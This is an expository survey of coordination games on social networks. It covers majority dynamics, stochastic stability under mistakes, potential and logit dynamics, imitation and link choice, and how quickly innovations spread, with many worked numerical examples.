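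Their theorem does not cover networks where the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any power of n. Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that 99% agreement is typical whenever the number of neighbours grows without limit. Unanimity is impossible with fewer than about log n neighbours, because some agents then have no links and never change.

Tran and Vu (2019) showed in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* that with p = 1/2 and at least 550 agents, a side that starts with six more than half the population wins within four rounds with probability at least 93%, however large the population is. They also simulated 10,000 networks of 10,000 agents, with 5,001 starting on one side and 4,999 on the other. The larger side won 94% of the time, usually in three rounds.

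In sparser networks the lead has to be larger. A surplus of x over half the population grows to about x√(pn) in the first round, while the random links alone produce fluctuations of about √n, so x must be well above 1/√p for the leading side to be reasonably sure of winning. Tran and Vu conjectured that a surplus of this size is also sufficient. *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs* (2025) proves unanimity for a surplus that, in sparse networks, is closer to p^(−3/2) n^(−1/2). For a million agents with 100 neighbours each, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, this is a surplus of 1,000, compared with the conjectured 100.

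All 10,000 of Tran and Vu's simulated populations became unanimous, even though Minzer, Sah and Sawhney proved that typical large networks of this kind have evenly divided equilibria. Populations that start from a nearly even random mix seem never to reach these equilibria, because one action's lead grows too fast for groups of like-minded neighbours to form.

### When A is slightly better

A payoff advantage for one action makes the outcome of a random start more predictable. *Best response dynamics on random graphs* (Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis, 2020) studies n agents who play a two-action game with each neighbour. If one equilibrium has an advantage over the other, and agents have more than a certain multiple of log n neighbours, the population agrees after a single round. This happens because an agent prefers the favoured action even when slightly less than half of her neighbours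 play it, and with enough neighbours, practically everyone sees close to half of them playing it.

Chellig and colleagues find a critical density above which the largest connected piece of the network reaches agreement in a number of rounds at most proportional to log n. This density is lower than the one at which the whole network becomes connected. Below the critical density, small groups keep a different action from the rest. For example, a person might have one link to the rest of the network and four other contacts who know only her. If all five start on B, four of her five neighbours are on B, so the group stays on B for any switching threshold above 1/5.

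In the count form, agreement takes longer because the threshold approaches 1/2 as degree rises. Suppose again that a million agents have 100 neighbours each, and that Δ = τ. An agent chooses A if at least 50 of her neighbours do. From an even random start, this has probability 0.54, so after one round A is ahead by about 80,000 agents. A chance lead of 1,000 for B would have grown to only about 8,000 in the same round, so A's small advantage outweighs it. Agents then increase A's lead by copying the majority.

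### Where populations freeze

The theorems about unanimity concern networks in which everyone has many neighbours who have little else in common. Benjamini and colleagues also studied random networks where everyone has exactly four neighbours. If the share starting on A is between 1/3 and 2/3, the population with high probability never becomes unanimous. Following a link from a person on B leads to someone with three other neighbours. If more than a third of people start on B, on average more than one of those three is on B too, so chains of people on B continue until some close into loops. These loops survive because each person on one has two of her four neighbours on B and keeps her action in a tie. Loops of people on A survive in the same way. Any material advantage for A would break up the loops on B.

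The treatment of ties, which can occur only when an agent has an even number of neighbours, seems to matter a good deal. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2021) reports 500 simulations for each number of neighbours, on random networks of 1,000 agents, with an even random start, equally good actions and one agent revising at a time. When everyone had three neighbours, the population froze after very few switches, with roughly half on each action. With four neighbours it reached full agreement, which contrasts with the theorem of Benjamini and colleagues. Some runs froze with 5, 7, 9 or 11 neighbours, but none did with 6, 8 or 10.

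Ties probably account for both the contrast and the odd-even pattern. An agent with an even number of neighbours can be indifferent between the two actions, and if indifferent agents sometimes switch, the border between the actions can move until only one action remains. Agents with an odd number of neighbours are never indifferent, so a border can freeze in place. The odd-even pattern disappeared in networks where agents had different numbers of neighbours. The results for best responders were the same with 2,000 and 4,000 agents, so freezing is not just an effect of small populations.

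When the actions had different payoffs, best responders with at least eight neighbours settled on the risk-dominant action. When the actions were equally good, agents who copied their most successful neighbour needed far more neighbours to reach agreement than best responders did. Even with 60 neighbours each, 1,000 of these imitators could stop changing actions before they all agreed, and larger populations needed more neighbours. With unequal payoffs and few neighbours, however, imitators could settle on the payoff-dominant action even when it was riskier.

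In a second set of simulations by Buskens and Snijders, agents shifted gradually towards their best response instead of adopting it at once, and only 2.3% of runs ended with both actions in use. The share was about 4% when the two actions were almost equally safe and about 0.1% when the threshold of the riskier one was above 2/3. Segmentation, measured as the proportion of unlinked pairs who are three or more steps apart, was the best predictor of a mixed outcome, while the density of links made hardly any difference. But these networks were small, and on average more than half of all possible links were present, so the low percentages may not carry over to large, sparse populations.

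Segmentation can also come from people choosing company that agrees with them. Dumitriu, Juo and Wang (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, redraw the network in every round, linking two of the N agents with probability a log N/N if they currently agree and b log N/N if they don't, where a > b > 1. An agent in the minority then meets mostly her own side unless the majority is larger by a factor of about a/b. If it is that large, everyone agrees within three rounds. If it is smaller, the time to agreement is about N raised to the power

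- (√(a × minority share) − √(b × majority share))²

Suppose agreeing agents are four times as likely to be linked as disagreeing ones, with a = 8 and b = 2. A majority of 80% wins within three rounds. With a majority of 60%, the exponent is about 0.48, so it takes roughly 80 rounds for 10,000 agents and 770 for a million. As the starting mix approaches an even split, the exponent approaches 1 and the time becomes roughly proportional to the population. The minority eventually gives way because links are redrawn each round, and chance gives a few of its members more links to the other side than to their own. If links were fixed, a minority whose members had enough links to one another would last for ever.

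## Mistakes and the long-run choice between conventions

If nobody makes mistakes, the starting pattern determines which equilibrium a population reaches, and the population then stays there. If people sometimes take the wrong action, because they are careless, new to the group or curious, no equilibrium is permanent. Enough mistakes close together can move the population from any pattern to any other, so the share of time it spends in each pattern in the long run does not depend on where it started.

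As mistakes become rarer, players usually spend nearly all of their time following one convention. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, published this result in the same issue of *Econometrica*. A pattern of choices is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

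### The potential

With material and network payoffs, one number for the whole pattern is enough to calculate the long run. Measure material payoffs relative to B's, add them up over all agents, and add τ for every link whose two ends match. The total is the potential, Φ:

- Φ = Δ × (number of agents on A) + τ × (number of links whose ends match)

Suppose an agent with d neighbours, m of them on A, switches from B to A. The material part of Φ rises by Δ. Her matching links go from d − m to m, so Φ changes by Δ + τm − τ(d − m), which equals the change in her own payoff. The potential Φ differs from the population's total payoff, which counts every matching link twice because both ends earn τ.

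In the two cliques of five joined by one link there are 21 links. With Δ = 1 and τ = 1/2, the potentials of the equilibria are:

| Pattern | Agents on A | Matching links | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-A | 10 | 21 | 10 + 10.5 = 20.5 |
| All-B | 0 | 21 | 0 + 10.5 = 10.5 |
| One clique on each action | 5 | 20 | 5 + 10 = 15 |

### The long-run distribution

Now let one randomly chosen agent revise at a time, using a noisy rule called the logit response. She chooses A with probability

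- exp(β × payoff from A) / [exp(β × payoff from A) + exp(β × payoff from B)]

where exp(x) is e to the power x and β is the precision of her choice. At β = 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to always playing the best response. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the all-A pattern above, an agent with four neighbours earns 3 by playing A and would earn nothing by playing B, so at β = 1 she errs 5% of the time. In all-B she earns 2 and would earn 1 from A, so she errs 27% of the time.

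To find the long-run shares, take two patterns, X and Y, that differ only in one agent's action, and let g be what she gains by moving from X to Y. She is equally likely to get the chance to revise in either pattern, and her neighbours do the same things in both. Under the logit rule she is therefore exp(βg) times as likely to move from X to Y as to move back. If the population spends exp(βg) times as long in Y as in X, moves in the two directions balance. Since g is the difference in potential, shares proportional to exp(βΦ) make every such pair balance at once, and the shares then stay constant:

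- long-run share of a pattern = exp(βΦ of that pattern) / (the sum of exp(βΦ) over all patterns)

*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) points out that physicists use the same process under the name Glauber dynamics, with 1/β as the temperature. Blume applied the process to players on a grid.

At β = 1, the two cliques spend about 245 times as long in all-A as in either split, and about 22,000 times as long in all-A as in all-B. They are in all-A 57% of the time, and for most of the rest one or two agents deviate from it. At β = 2, they are in all-A 98% of the time. As β grows without limit, only the patterns with the highest potential Φ keep a positive share of the time, so *Coordination problems on networks revisited* can find these patterns by maximizing Φ instead of analysing the random process.

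If Δ is positive, all-A has the highest potential Φ on every connected network and at every weight τ, because it has the most agents on A and no mismatched links. Its potential exceeds that of all-B by Δ times the number of agents, regardless of τ. Each mismatched link lowers Φ by τ, so a larger τ makes mixed patterns rarer at a given β. It also makes moves between the two conventions rarer, so the starting pattern affects the population for longer.

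If Δ is zero, all-A and all-B tie, and every mixed pattern on a connected network has a lower potential because at least one link is mismatched. When β is large, the population therefore spends about half its time on each convention, with long periods of agreement between switches. When β is moderate, it also spends substantial time in mixed patterns whose potential is nearly as high. For example, a split in which the two cliques follow different conventions has only one mismatched link. With τ = 1/2, the population spends 1.6 times as long in all-A as in a given split at β = 1, and about 150 times as long at β = 10.

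### When the long run favours the worse convention

The same method works for agents who play a two-action game with every neighbour. In the game from the first section, two neighbours on A earn 3 each and two on B earn 4 each. When they differ, the one on A earns 2 and the one on B earns nothing. An agent therefore loses 3 by deviating from a match on A and 2 by deviating from a match on B, so each A–A link adds 3 to the potential, each B–B link adds 2, and a mismatch adds nothing. All-A has the highest potential, although everyone would earn more in all-B. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) states that, in general, the long-run probability concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

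Blume warns against reading too much into this kind of result. However rare mistakes are, the population never settles. It keeps returning to patterns where most people play the other action, though it spends relatively less time in them. The result holds if mistakes die out slowly enough, but fails if they die out quickly.

### Counting mistakes

In the models of Mailath and colleagues and of Young, an agent errs with some small probability ε regardless of how much the mistake lowers her payoff, unlike under the logit rule. Mailath and colleagues let everyone interact with everyone. In Young's model, one player for each role plays in each round, choosing the best reply to a sample of recent rounds. In both models, a change that needs r simultaneous mistakes has a probability of order ε^r, so when ε is tiny, its likelihood depends almost entirely on the number of mistakes it needs.

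Suppose 101 people all interact with one another, and A is the better choice when at least 2/5 of the others play it, as in the game above. Starting from all-B, 40 people have to err before the remaining B players are willing to switch. Starting from all-A, 60 have to err, because each remaining A player then sees 40 others on A, exactly the threshold. If people err once in a hundred choices, 40 mistakes are roughly 10⁴⁰ times as likely as 60, so all-A is the only stochastically stable convention. Both events are too rare to expect in any real population.

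Ellison (2000) turned this comparison into a general test in *Basins of Attraction*. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction, the set of patterns from which best responses lead back to it. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the least favourable other pattern. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one. For the 101 people, all-A has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40.

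The test also works for the two cliques at Δ = 1 and τ = 1/2, if indifferent agents may choose either action. From all-B, one mistake in a clique leaves the other ordinary members indifferent. If one of them moves to A, the rest follow. The bridge agent in the second clique has one neighbour on A and needs two, so a member of the second clique must also make a mistake. The coradius of all-A is therefore 2. Starting from all-A, three members of the same clique must make mistakes before a fourth is willing to join them, so the radius is 3.

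Counting mistakes in this way can exaggerate how hard a convention is to reach, because a population may get there in small steps, resting at stable patterns between them. Ellison compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much sooner if a mouse with a flap of skin can survive. His modified coradius therefore subtracts the radius of each stable pattern along the way from the count.

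This matters on a grid whose edges wrap round, where everyone has four neighbours. Suppose A is risk-dominant. If two diagonal neighbours switch to A by mistake, the two people adjacent to both can follow, and the four then form one of the stable squares described in the previous section. After that, one mistake next to an edge of the square is enough for another row to join, and A can spread across the grid in this way. Weidenholzer shows that the modified coradius of all-A is at most 2. Its radius is at least the length of the grid's shorter side, because fewer mistakes than that leave at least one full row and one full column on A, and these can bring everyone else back to A. On a 20 by 20 grid, the radius is therefore at least 20, while the modified coradius is at most 2.

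Ellison's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* shows that the condition sometimes identifies no stable outcome, or only a set that contains the stable outcome along with others, and replaces it with a necessary and sufficient condition.

### Any network, with equally likely mistakes

Peski proved in 2010 that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on every network when all mistakes are equally likely, a question that had been open for years. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton 2018) explains the condition behind the proof. Suppose that, for any two patterns in which everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second, switches to B in the first are never more likely than switches to A in the second. Then all-A is stochastically stable. Risk dominance guarantees this condition. Newton shows that the result still holds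 when agents follow different rules, provided each rule meets the condition, and whether agents revise together or separately. His result also covers the share form, where no exact potential exists if linked agents have different numbers of neighbours.

Peski's theorem does not rule out a second stable convention, and a star has one. Suppose ten leaves are linked to a centre, with Δ = 1 and τ = 2. If everyone plays A and the centre switches to B by mistake, each leaf prefers to follow. Six leaves have to switch before the centre next revises, because she would return to A if five or more leaves still played it. If one random agent revises at a time, six leaves switch in time with probability 5/11. If everyone plays B and the centre switches to A by mistake, only five leaves have to follow, which happens with probability 6/11. One mistake can overturn either convention, so as mistakes become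 rare the population spends about 55% of its time on A and 45% on B.

Under the logit rule, all-A has a potential of 31 on this star and all-B has 20, so at β = 1 the population spends about 60,000 times as long in all-A. The centre loses 21 by leaving all-A and 19 by leaving all-B. The rules differ because logit agents make a mistake less often when they lose more by it, while agents under the other rule make all mistakes equally often.

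### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question the assumption that people err equally often in every situation. If mistakes are experiments, people who are doing well have less reason to experiment. In their example, two players who both choose the payoff-dominant action earn 8 each, and two who both choose the risk-dominant action earn 6 each. People err with probability ε near the risk-dominant convention and ε^α near the payoff-dominant one. In a large population, the long-run prediction switches from the risk-dominant to the payoff-dominant convention once α exceeds 3/2.

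In the example with 101 people, if α = 2, each mistake in all-B is as unlikely as two mistakes in all-A. The 40 mistakes needed to leave all-B then count as 80, while leaving all-A still takes 60, so all-B becomes the stable convention. If ε is 1%, people err once in 100 choices in all-A and once in 10,000 in all-B. If people instead erred twice as often in all-A as in all-B, however small ε became, all-A would remain stable in the limit, because this constant factor is outweighed by the twenty extra mistakes needed to leave all-A. The stable convention changes only if the two error rates fall at different speeds as ε shrinks.

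Bergin and Lipman proved that for any long-run outcome the process without mistakes allows, including any mixture of conventions, some set of error rates, all shrinking to zero, leads to that outcome. This holds whatever the mechanism by which mistakes affect behaviour. Rare mistakes therefore select a convention only if one restricts how the error rates vary, so a theorist who wants a prediction needs to explain why people err.

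van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supply one. Their players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, but care is costly and perfect care is infinitely so. A player then takes more care where a mistake would cost her more. With one simple cost function, her error rate is δ/(δ + loss), where δ measures how costly care is. At δ = 0.01, a mistake that costs 3 happens 0.33% of the time and one that costs 2 happens 0.50% of the time. In a game where both players have the same payoffs, a mistake always costs more in the risk-dominant convention. That convention is therefore harder to leave for two reasons: it takes more mistakes, and each mistake is less likely.

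When the two players have different payoffs, one of them may lose little by deviating from the risk-dominant convention. For these games, van Damme and Weibull need conditions on the cost functions to keep the error rates shrinking at the same speed, and they give an example where the conditions fail and the other convention can persist. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) applies their approach to games on networks and derives rules similar to logit.

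Kolstad's *Evolution with endogenous mutations* argues that this reply does not depend on the cost of care, and that the result comes from assuming that players attend to what a mistake would lose them. This seems right, so the disagreement is about what makes people deviate less often. In the game above, people earn 4 in all-B and 3 in all-A, so if satisfied people experiment less, they experiment less in all-B. A mistake loses a player 2 in all-B and 3 in all-A, so if people take more care to avoid larger losses, they err less in all-A. Which convention lasts depends on which motive is stronger, and the theory cannot settle that.

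The two motives do not conflict when payoffs consist of a material part and a reward τ for each matching neighbour. An agent with d neighbours earns Δ more in all-A than in all-B, and a mistake costs her τd + Δ in all-A but τd − Δ in all-B. The prediction would reverse only if people made more mistakes in the convention where they earn more and where mistakes cost them more, so the objection is weaker here than in games where risk and payoff dominance disagree.

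Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi give a different reply, based on local interaction. As Weidenholzer explains, the risk-dominant action can spread round a ring from a small cluster. Reaching all-A therefore takes a fixed number of mistakes, while leaving it takes more mistakes on a larger ring. Suppose 101 people stand in a ring and each interacts with the two people on either side. Two adjacent mistakes, which count as four if α = 2, are enough to start A spreading, while leaving all-A takes at least 33. The error rates that reversed the prediction when everyone met everyone therefore do not change it on the ring.

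Local interaction also weakens an objection by Kim and Wong. Add to the game a third action, C, that is worse than A and B whatever others do, but hurts anyone playing A twice as much as anyone playing B. If the harm is large enough, a single person who plays C by mistake makes B the best response for everybody in a fully mixed population. One mistake is then enough to overturn all-A, while overturning all-B takes more than one. On a ring where each person has two neighbours, the same mistake affects only the people nearby, and they return to A if the ring has at least five people.

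### Copying the successful

Imitation can favour the payoff-dominant action. In a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, people pair off at random in each round and copy whoever earned the most. Suppose everyone plays A in the game above and two people switch to B by mistake. If they meet, they earn 4 each, more than anybody else, and everyone may copy them. Leaving all-B takes mistakes by half the population, because with fewer mistakes at least two B players must meet, and they would earn the most. All-B is therefore stochastically stable with six or more people.

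The random pairing is essential. Mailath and colleagues' original rule, which Weidenholzer notes was also a form of imitation, compared average earnings over all possible pairs and led to the risk-dominant convention. Under that rule, two people on B among many on A have a low average because they earn 4 only from each other.

On a ring, the result depends on the number of neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, two adjacent people on B earn 4 each, while the people on A next to them earn 3 + 2 = 5. The people on B copy them and return to A, and in the long run the population settles on A. With three neighbours on each side, the middle two of six adjacent people on B each have five neighbours on B and earn 20, while nobody on A can earn more than 18. People on A copy the middle two if they can see them, so B spreads. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer prove that in a large enough ring, the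 payoff-dominant action wins once neighbourhoods exceed a size that depends on the payoffs. If people can also see the payoffs of others slightly beyond their own neighbourhood, a small cluster on the payoff-dominant action can spread in the same way.

Newton gives a condition under which an action becomes the long-run convention on any network when people imitate the best. Matching on that action must give at least as high a payoff as matching on the other, and in a mismatch its player must get at least as much as the other player. B fails this condition in the game above because a mismatch gives 0 to the player on B and 2 to the player on A. With the material-plus-network payoff, A meets both requirements, so imitation and best response favour the same convention.

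### Moving away and choosing links

In a model by Jeffrey Ely, people choose both a location and an action. There are two locations, and each person earns the average payoff from playing with everyone at her location. If everyone is at one location playing A, and one person mistakenly moves to the empty one and plays B, the others can earn 4 by joining her and playing B, so they do. With 100 people, one mistake is enough to reach the payoff-dominant convention, while leaving it takes 40.

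Limits on movement can prevent this. Anwar supposes that each location can hold only a certain share of the population. With the payoffs above, both locations end up on A if that share is below 60%. If it is between 60% and 100%, one location fills to capacity and settles on B in the long run, while the people who could not get in settle on A at the other. The local conventions then last even though everyone has the same preferences. Differences between people can also produce a lasting split. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) find in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* that this can happen if two groups differ only in their attitude to risk.

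Goyal and Vega-Redondo let people choose their links, each at a cost. In the version that Weidenholzer presents, a person earns only from the links she pays for, and payoffs add up over links. With the payoffs above, the risk-dominant action, A, is the long-run convention if a link costs less than 1, and the payoff-dominant action, B, is if it costs more. When links cost little, everyone links to everyone, as in the example of 101 people. At a cost of 1.5, someone playing B drops her links to A players because they would earn her nothing. She then switches to A only if at least 57% of the others play it, up from 40%, so it takes fewer mistakes to move everyone from A to B than from B to A.

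In Ely's model, people can move freely and end up on B, whereas people who can form links at almost no cost end up on A. Weidenholzer attributes this to the difference between average and total payoffs, which also separates the share form from the count form. A person who earns the average payoff prefers a few partners on B to many on A, but one who earns the total may prefer the many on A. Staudigl and Weidenholzer find that limiting how many links each person can have restores B's advantage, because people then have to choose their partners carefully.

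This advantage weakens if people also earn from links that others make to them. Cui and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Lock-in through passive connections*, describe seven people who can each make one link. If an A player has a link from another A player, she would lose that match by switching, so she may stay on A even when she could link to a B player. The population can be in equilibrium with everyone on A, everyone on B, or some on each. A series of single mistakes can lead from any of these equilibria to any other, so all three are stochastically stable. In large populations of this kind, all-A is not stochastically stable, because reaching it takes more and more mistakes as the population grows.

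## How long a common action takes to arrive

Stochastic stability ranks conventions by the share of time a population spends in each over the long run. A population that starts on a lower-ranked convention may take so long to leave it that the ranking has no practical use. How long this takes depends mostly on how many people have to make mistakes at about the same time, which depends on the network.

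### Everyone together, and neighbours on a circle

In the earlier example of 101 people who all interact with one another, with a threshold of 2/5, it takes 40 mistakes to leave all-B. Using Ellison's radius and coradius, Weidenholzer gives an expected wait of order ε^(−(N − 1)q*), where ε is the chance that a person errs in a given period, N is the population size and q* is the threshold. If ε is 1%, this is 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰ periods. Any 40 people will do, but the formula leaves out the number of ways to choose them, which is about 2 × 10²⁸. If everyone revises in every period, the wait is therefore nearer 10⁵² periods, which at one period a day is far longer than the age of the universe, about 5 × 10¹² days.

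When Mailath and colleagues published their model, they recognised that independent mistakes can take too long to replace a convention in a large population. Their example, which Weidenholzer repeats, is the QWERTY keyboard. Many people regard it as inefficient, but it has too many users for independent mistakes to replace it in any reasonable time.

On Ellison's circle, each person interacts with the k nearest people on either side. Suppose k is 2, so that everyone has four neighbours, and a person prefers A when at least two of them play it. If one person plays A by mistake, nobody else wants to switch. If two adjacent people do so, the person on either side of the pair has two neighbours on A and wants to join, while each member of the pair has only one and wants to switch back. When people revise one at a time, the cluster grows if one of the two outsiders revises before either member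 of the pair, which happens about half the time. Once the cluster has three people, each member has at least two neighbours on A and stays. The cluster then grows whenever someone just outside it revises, until it covers the whole circle.

For any k, a cluster of k adjacent people can grow in this way, because the person next to it has k of her 2k neighbours on A, and half is enough for a risk-dominant action. The expected wait is of order ε^(−k), whatever the size of the population. With ε at 1% and a threshold of 2/5, the two formulas give:

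| Population | Mistakes needed if everyone interacts | Order of the wait | Order of the wait on a circle with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 101 | 40 | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁴ |
| 1,001 | 400 | 10⁸⁰⁰ | 10⁴ |

With k = 2, most people on any long circle are on A after roughly 1/ε periods, or 100 when ε = 0.01, because clusters start in many places. A cluster reaches a given person within t periods if it starts near enough and early enough. About t² combinations of place and time qualify, and a cluster starts at each with probability of order ε². A single cluster that gained two people per period would need half a million periods to go round a circle of a million.

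A wait that does not grow with the population can still be very long. With ten neighbours on each side and a threshold of 2/5, eight people close together must err, the same number as in a fully mixed population of 21. The wait is then about ε^(−8) periods, or 10¹⁶ when ε = 0.01. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in a large, fully mixed population, while mistakes and the responses to them may determine it when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

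### Small close-knit groups

A common action arrives quickly on a circle, but a circle is a special case, and H. Peyton Young looked for the property that makes it fast. *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* begins with the example of doctors, among whom willingness to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline spread through professional contacts. Young explains fast spread with an idea from his 1998 book *Individual Strategy and Social Structure*. A small close-knit group can take up A by itself and keep it while everyone around still plays B. Many such groups can change independently, so the population does not have to wait for many people to switch at once by chance.

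Montanari and Saberi restate Young's definition in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*. A group is r-close-knit if, for every subset of the group, including the whole group, the number of links joining a member of the subset to a member of the group is at least r times the subset's total degree.

The potential explains why this ratio matters. Rescale payoffs so that a link with both ends on A adds 1 − q* to the potential, a link with both ends on B adds q*, and a mismatched link adds nothing. Suppose the group plays A and everyone outside it plays B. Now let a subset of the group return to B, where D is the subset's total degree and L is the number of links within the group that have at least one end in the subset. The potential loses 1 − q* on each of the L links that matched on A and gains q* on each of the D − L links that now match on B, a net change of q*D − L. If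 L/D is above q* for every subset, any return to B lowers the potential, so the group spends most of its time on A when mistakes are rare. If outsiders also adopt A, the group has even less reason to return to B.

Young's theorem covers families of networks in which, for every r below 1/2, each person belongs to an r-close-knit group no larger than some fixed size. In these networks, if mistakes are rare enough, the time until nearly everyone is very likely to be playing A has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of people.

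The necessary group size differs greatly between networks. On a circle where everyone has two neighbours, v adjacent people have v − 1 links among them and a total degree of 2v, so the whole group's ratio of internal links to total degree is (v − 1)/(2v). This exceeds the threshold of 2/5 once the group has six people. On a grid, a square with s people on each side has the ratio (s − 1)/(2s), so the square needs 36 people. When 101 people all interact with one another, the group needs 82 of them, so no small group can go first. A threshold closer to 1/2 also requires larger groups. At 0.49, the circle needs 51 people and the square on the grid needs 2,601.

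### A measure of the obstacle

Montanari and Saberi found that a quantity they call the tilted cutwidth determines the wait on any network when agents follow the logit rule and mistakes are rare. For a population that starts on B, the calculation considers every order in which people could switch to A, one at a time. The value after each switch is the number of mismatched links, minus (1 − 2q*) for each neighbour of each person who has switched. Each order has a highest value, and the tilted cutwidth is the lowest of these across all orders. Their full measure, Γ*, also allows for the worst starting pattern. As the precision β grows, the wait grows like exp(2βΓ*).

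Up to a constant factor, the obstacle is the deepest fall in potential on the way to all-A. Montanari and Saberi prove that the easiest path from the worst start never requires anyone to switch back to B. The values below are for a threshold of 2/5 and a start at all-B.

| Network | People on A at the hardest point | Mismatched links | Bonus | Obstacle | Obstacle relative to the first switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
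| Circle, two neighbours each | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Large grid | 7 | 12 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 101 people, all linked | 40 | 2,440 | 800 | 1,640 | 20.5 |

The last column accounts for logit agents making fewer mistakes when they have more neighbours, because each mistake loses them more. When mistakes are very rare, the wait is roughly the odds against a first mistake, raised to the power in that column. On the circle, the first mistake is the only obstacle. On the grid, the patch has to reach seven people before growing further becomes easier than shrinking. At a threshold of 0.49, the hardest point on the grid comes when the patch has about 600 people, and the power rises from 2 to 13. If the two actions are equally good, the wait on a grid grows exponentially with the square root of the population.

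In a random network where everyone has four neighbours, small groups contain hardly any closed loops. A connected group of t people without loops has t − 1 links inside it and 4t − 2(t − 1) = 2t + 2 links to the outside. Each new member adds two mismatched links and a bonus of only 0.8, so the obstacle keeps rising until the group is a sizeable part of the population, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of people. If the threshold is 1/4 or less, the obstacle does not rise as the group grows, because each new member's bonus is at least 2.

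Montanari and Saberi prove that the obstacle stays bounded on every network whose members are spread through space with limited crowding and link only within a fixed distance. If A's advantage is small enough, the obstacle grows in proportion to the population on random networks, on networks where newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links, and on grids with many added long-distance links. If the links added to a grid are mostly short, A spreads as it does on the plain grid, but small, densely linked regions of roughly log N people delay it at the end.

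An infectious disease spreads fastest on the networks where a common action takes longest to arrive in this game. One infected contact can be enough to pass on a disease, so long links take it to new places and people with many contacts speed it up. In the game, a long link gives a person one neighbour on A while her other neighbours still play B, and people with many contacts are the hardest to persuade to switch.

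Some other models of social spread rank networks differently from the game. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that random long links speed up adoption after minor changes to the usual threshold model. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2025) compares how far behaviours spread. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the parameter space. Clustering tends to help only when adoption is nearly deterministic. Montanari and Saberi's theorem concerns that limit, so the results are compatible, but the theorem's ranking of networks is a poor guide to behaviours that people often take up without much encouragement.

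### A bound for every network

Mistakes in real populations may be common. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, asked how good an innovation has to be for it to spread quickly on every network, whatever its shape or size. They define three quantities:

- The payoff gain, α, is the relative advantage of the innovation, A, over the status quo, B, as in Ye and Zino's model, where a match pays 1 + α on A and 1 on B. The threshold is then 1/(2 + α).
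- The initial error rate, ε, is the probability that a person who revises chooses A when none of her neighbours plays it.
- A revision period is the time in which each person revises once on average.

Diffusion is fast if the expected time until half the population plays A has an upper bound that does not depend on population size. For logit agents with an initial error rate of at least 5%, this holds on every network if the gain is above 83%. If the gain is at least 150%, the wait averages under 80 revision periods. In the share form of the material-plus-network payoff, gains of 83% and 150% correspond to material advantages of about 0.29τ and 0.43τ, respectively.

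The proof uses the population's average response instead of tracking clusters. Let f(x) be the probability that a person chooses A when a share x of her neighbours plays it. If everyone has the same degree, the average of these shares equals the share of the population on A. People's shares can differ widely, so the average of f may be lower than f at the average share, but it cannot be lower than the value, at that share, of the highest convex curve that fits underneath f. If this curve is above 1/2 by a margin μ at x = 1/2, the expected number of adopters rises from any pattern with fewer than half on A, and the wait is at most 0.42/μ periods. For networks with unequal degrees, the bound is 1/μ. With an error rate of 5% and a gain of 150%, μ is about 0.0145, so the bounds are about 29 and 69 periods.

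Suppose a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, people review their choice once a week, and at first nine in ten of those reviewing keep the old technology. Kreindler and Young calculate that the new technology will be widely used in less than seven months on any network.

When degrees differ, this result weights each person by her number of links. On a star, the weighted share reaches one half as soon as the centre adopts, even if all the leaves still play B. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) counts people instead, and its bound also holds for one-way links and for networks that keep changing. The paper uses the share form, with a material payoff and a coordination payoff. Its bound is looser, at about 420 periods for half the population with the 5% error rate and 150% gain.

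The model also assumes that a person's error rate depends on the share of her neighbours who play A, not on how many neighbours she has. Kreindler and Young justify this by supposing that a random shock affects all of a person's interactions in a period. In the count form, ordinary logit errors do depend on the number of neighbours, so the bound does not apply directly.

### When the gain is too small

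Young had already proved in 2011 that diffusion is fast on any network if α is greater than D − 2, where D is the largest number of neighbours anyone has. Above that threshold, one neighbour on A is enough to make a person switch. With ten neighbours, the gain must exceed 800%, compared with the 83% that Kreindler and Young need at an error rate of 5%.

The general bound gives no guarantee for gains below 83%, but diffusion may still be fast on particular networks. Suppose people on a circle, each with two neighbours, play the game with a threshold of 2/5, which has a gain of 50%. At an initial error rate of 5%, a person chooses A with probability 5% if neither neighbour is on A, 68% if one is, and 99% if both are. The same method then gives a margin of 0.019 and a wait of less than 23 periods, however many people there are.

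At the same gain and error rate, a fully mixed population can get stuck with few people playing A. When 10% of people play A, those who revise choose A about 10% of the time, so the share stays there. When 20% play A, those who revise choose it only 19% of the time, so the share tends to fall back. Only above about 25% does it tend to keep rising. A population of 101 can get from 10% to 25% by chance, and it takes about 84 periods on average to reach a majority. With 1,001 people it takes about 2 million periods, and with 10,001 about 10⁵⁰. Arieli and colleagues describe the same problem and show that on some families of networks the expected wait grows without limit as the population grows.

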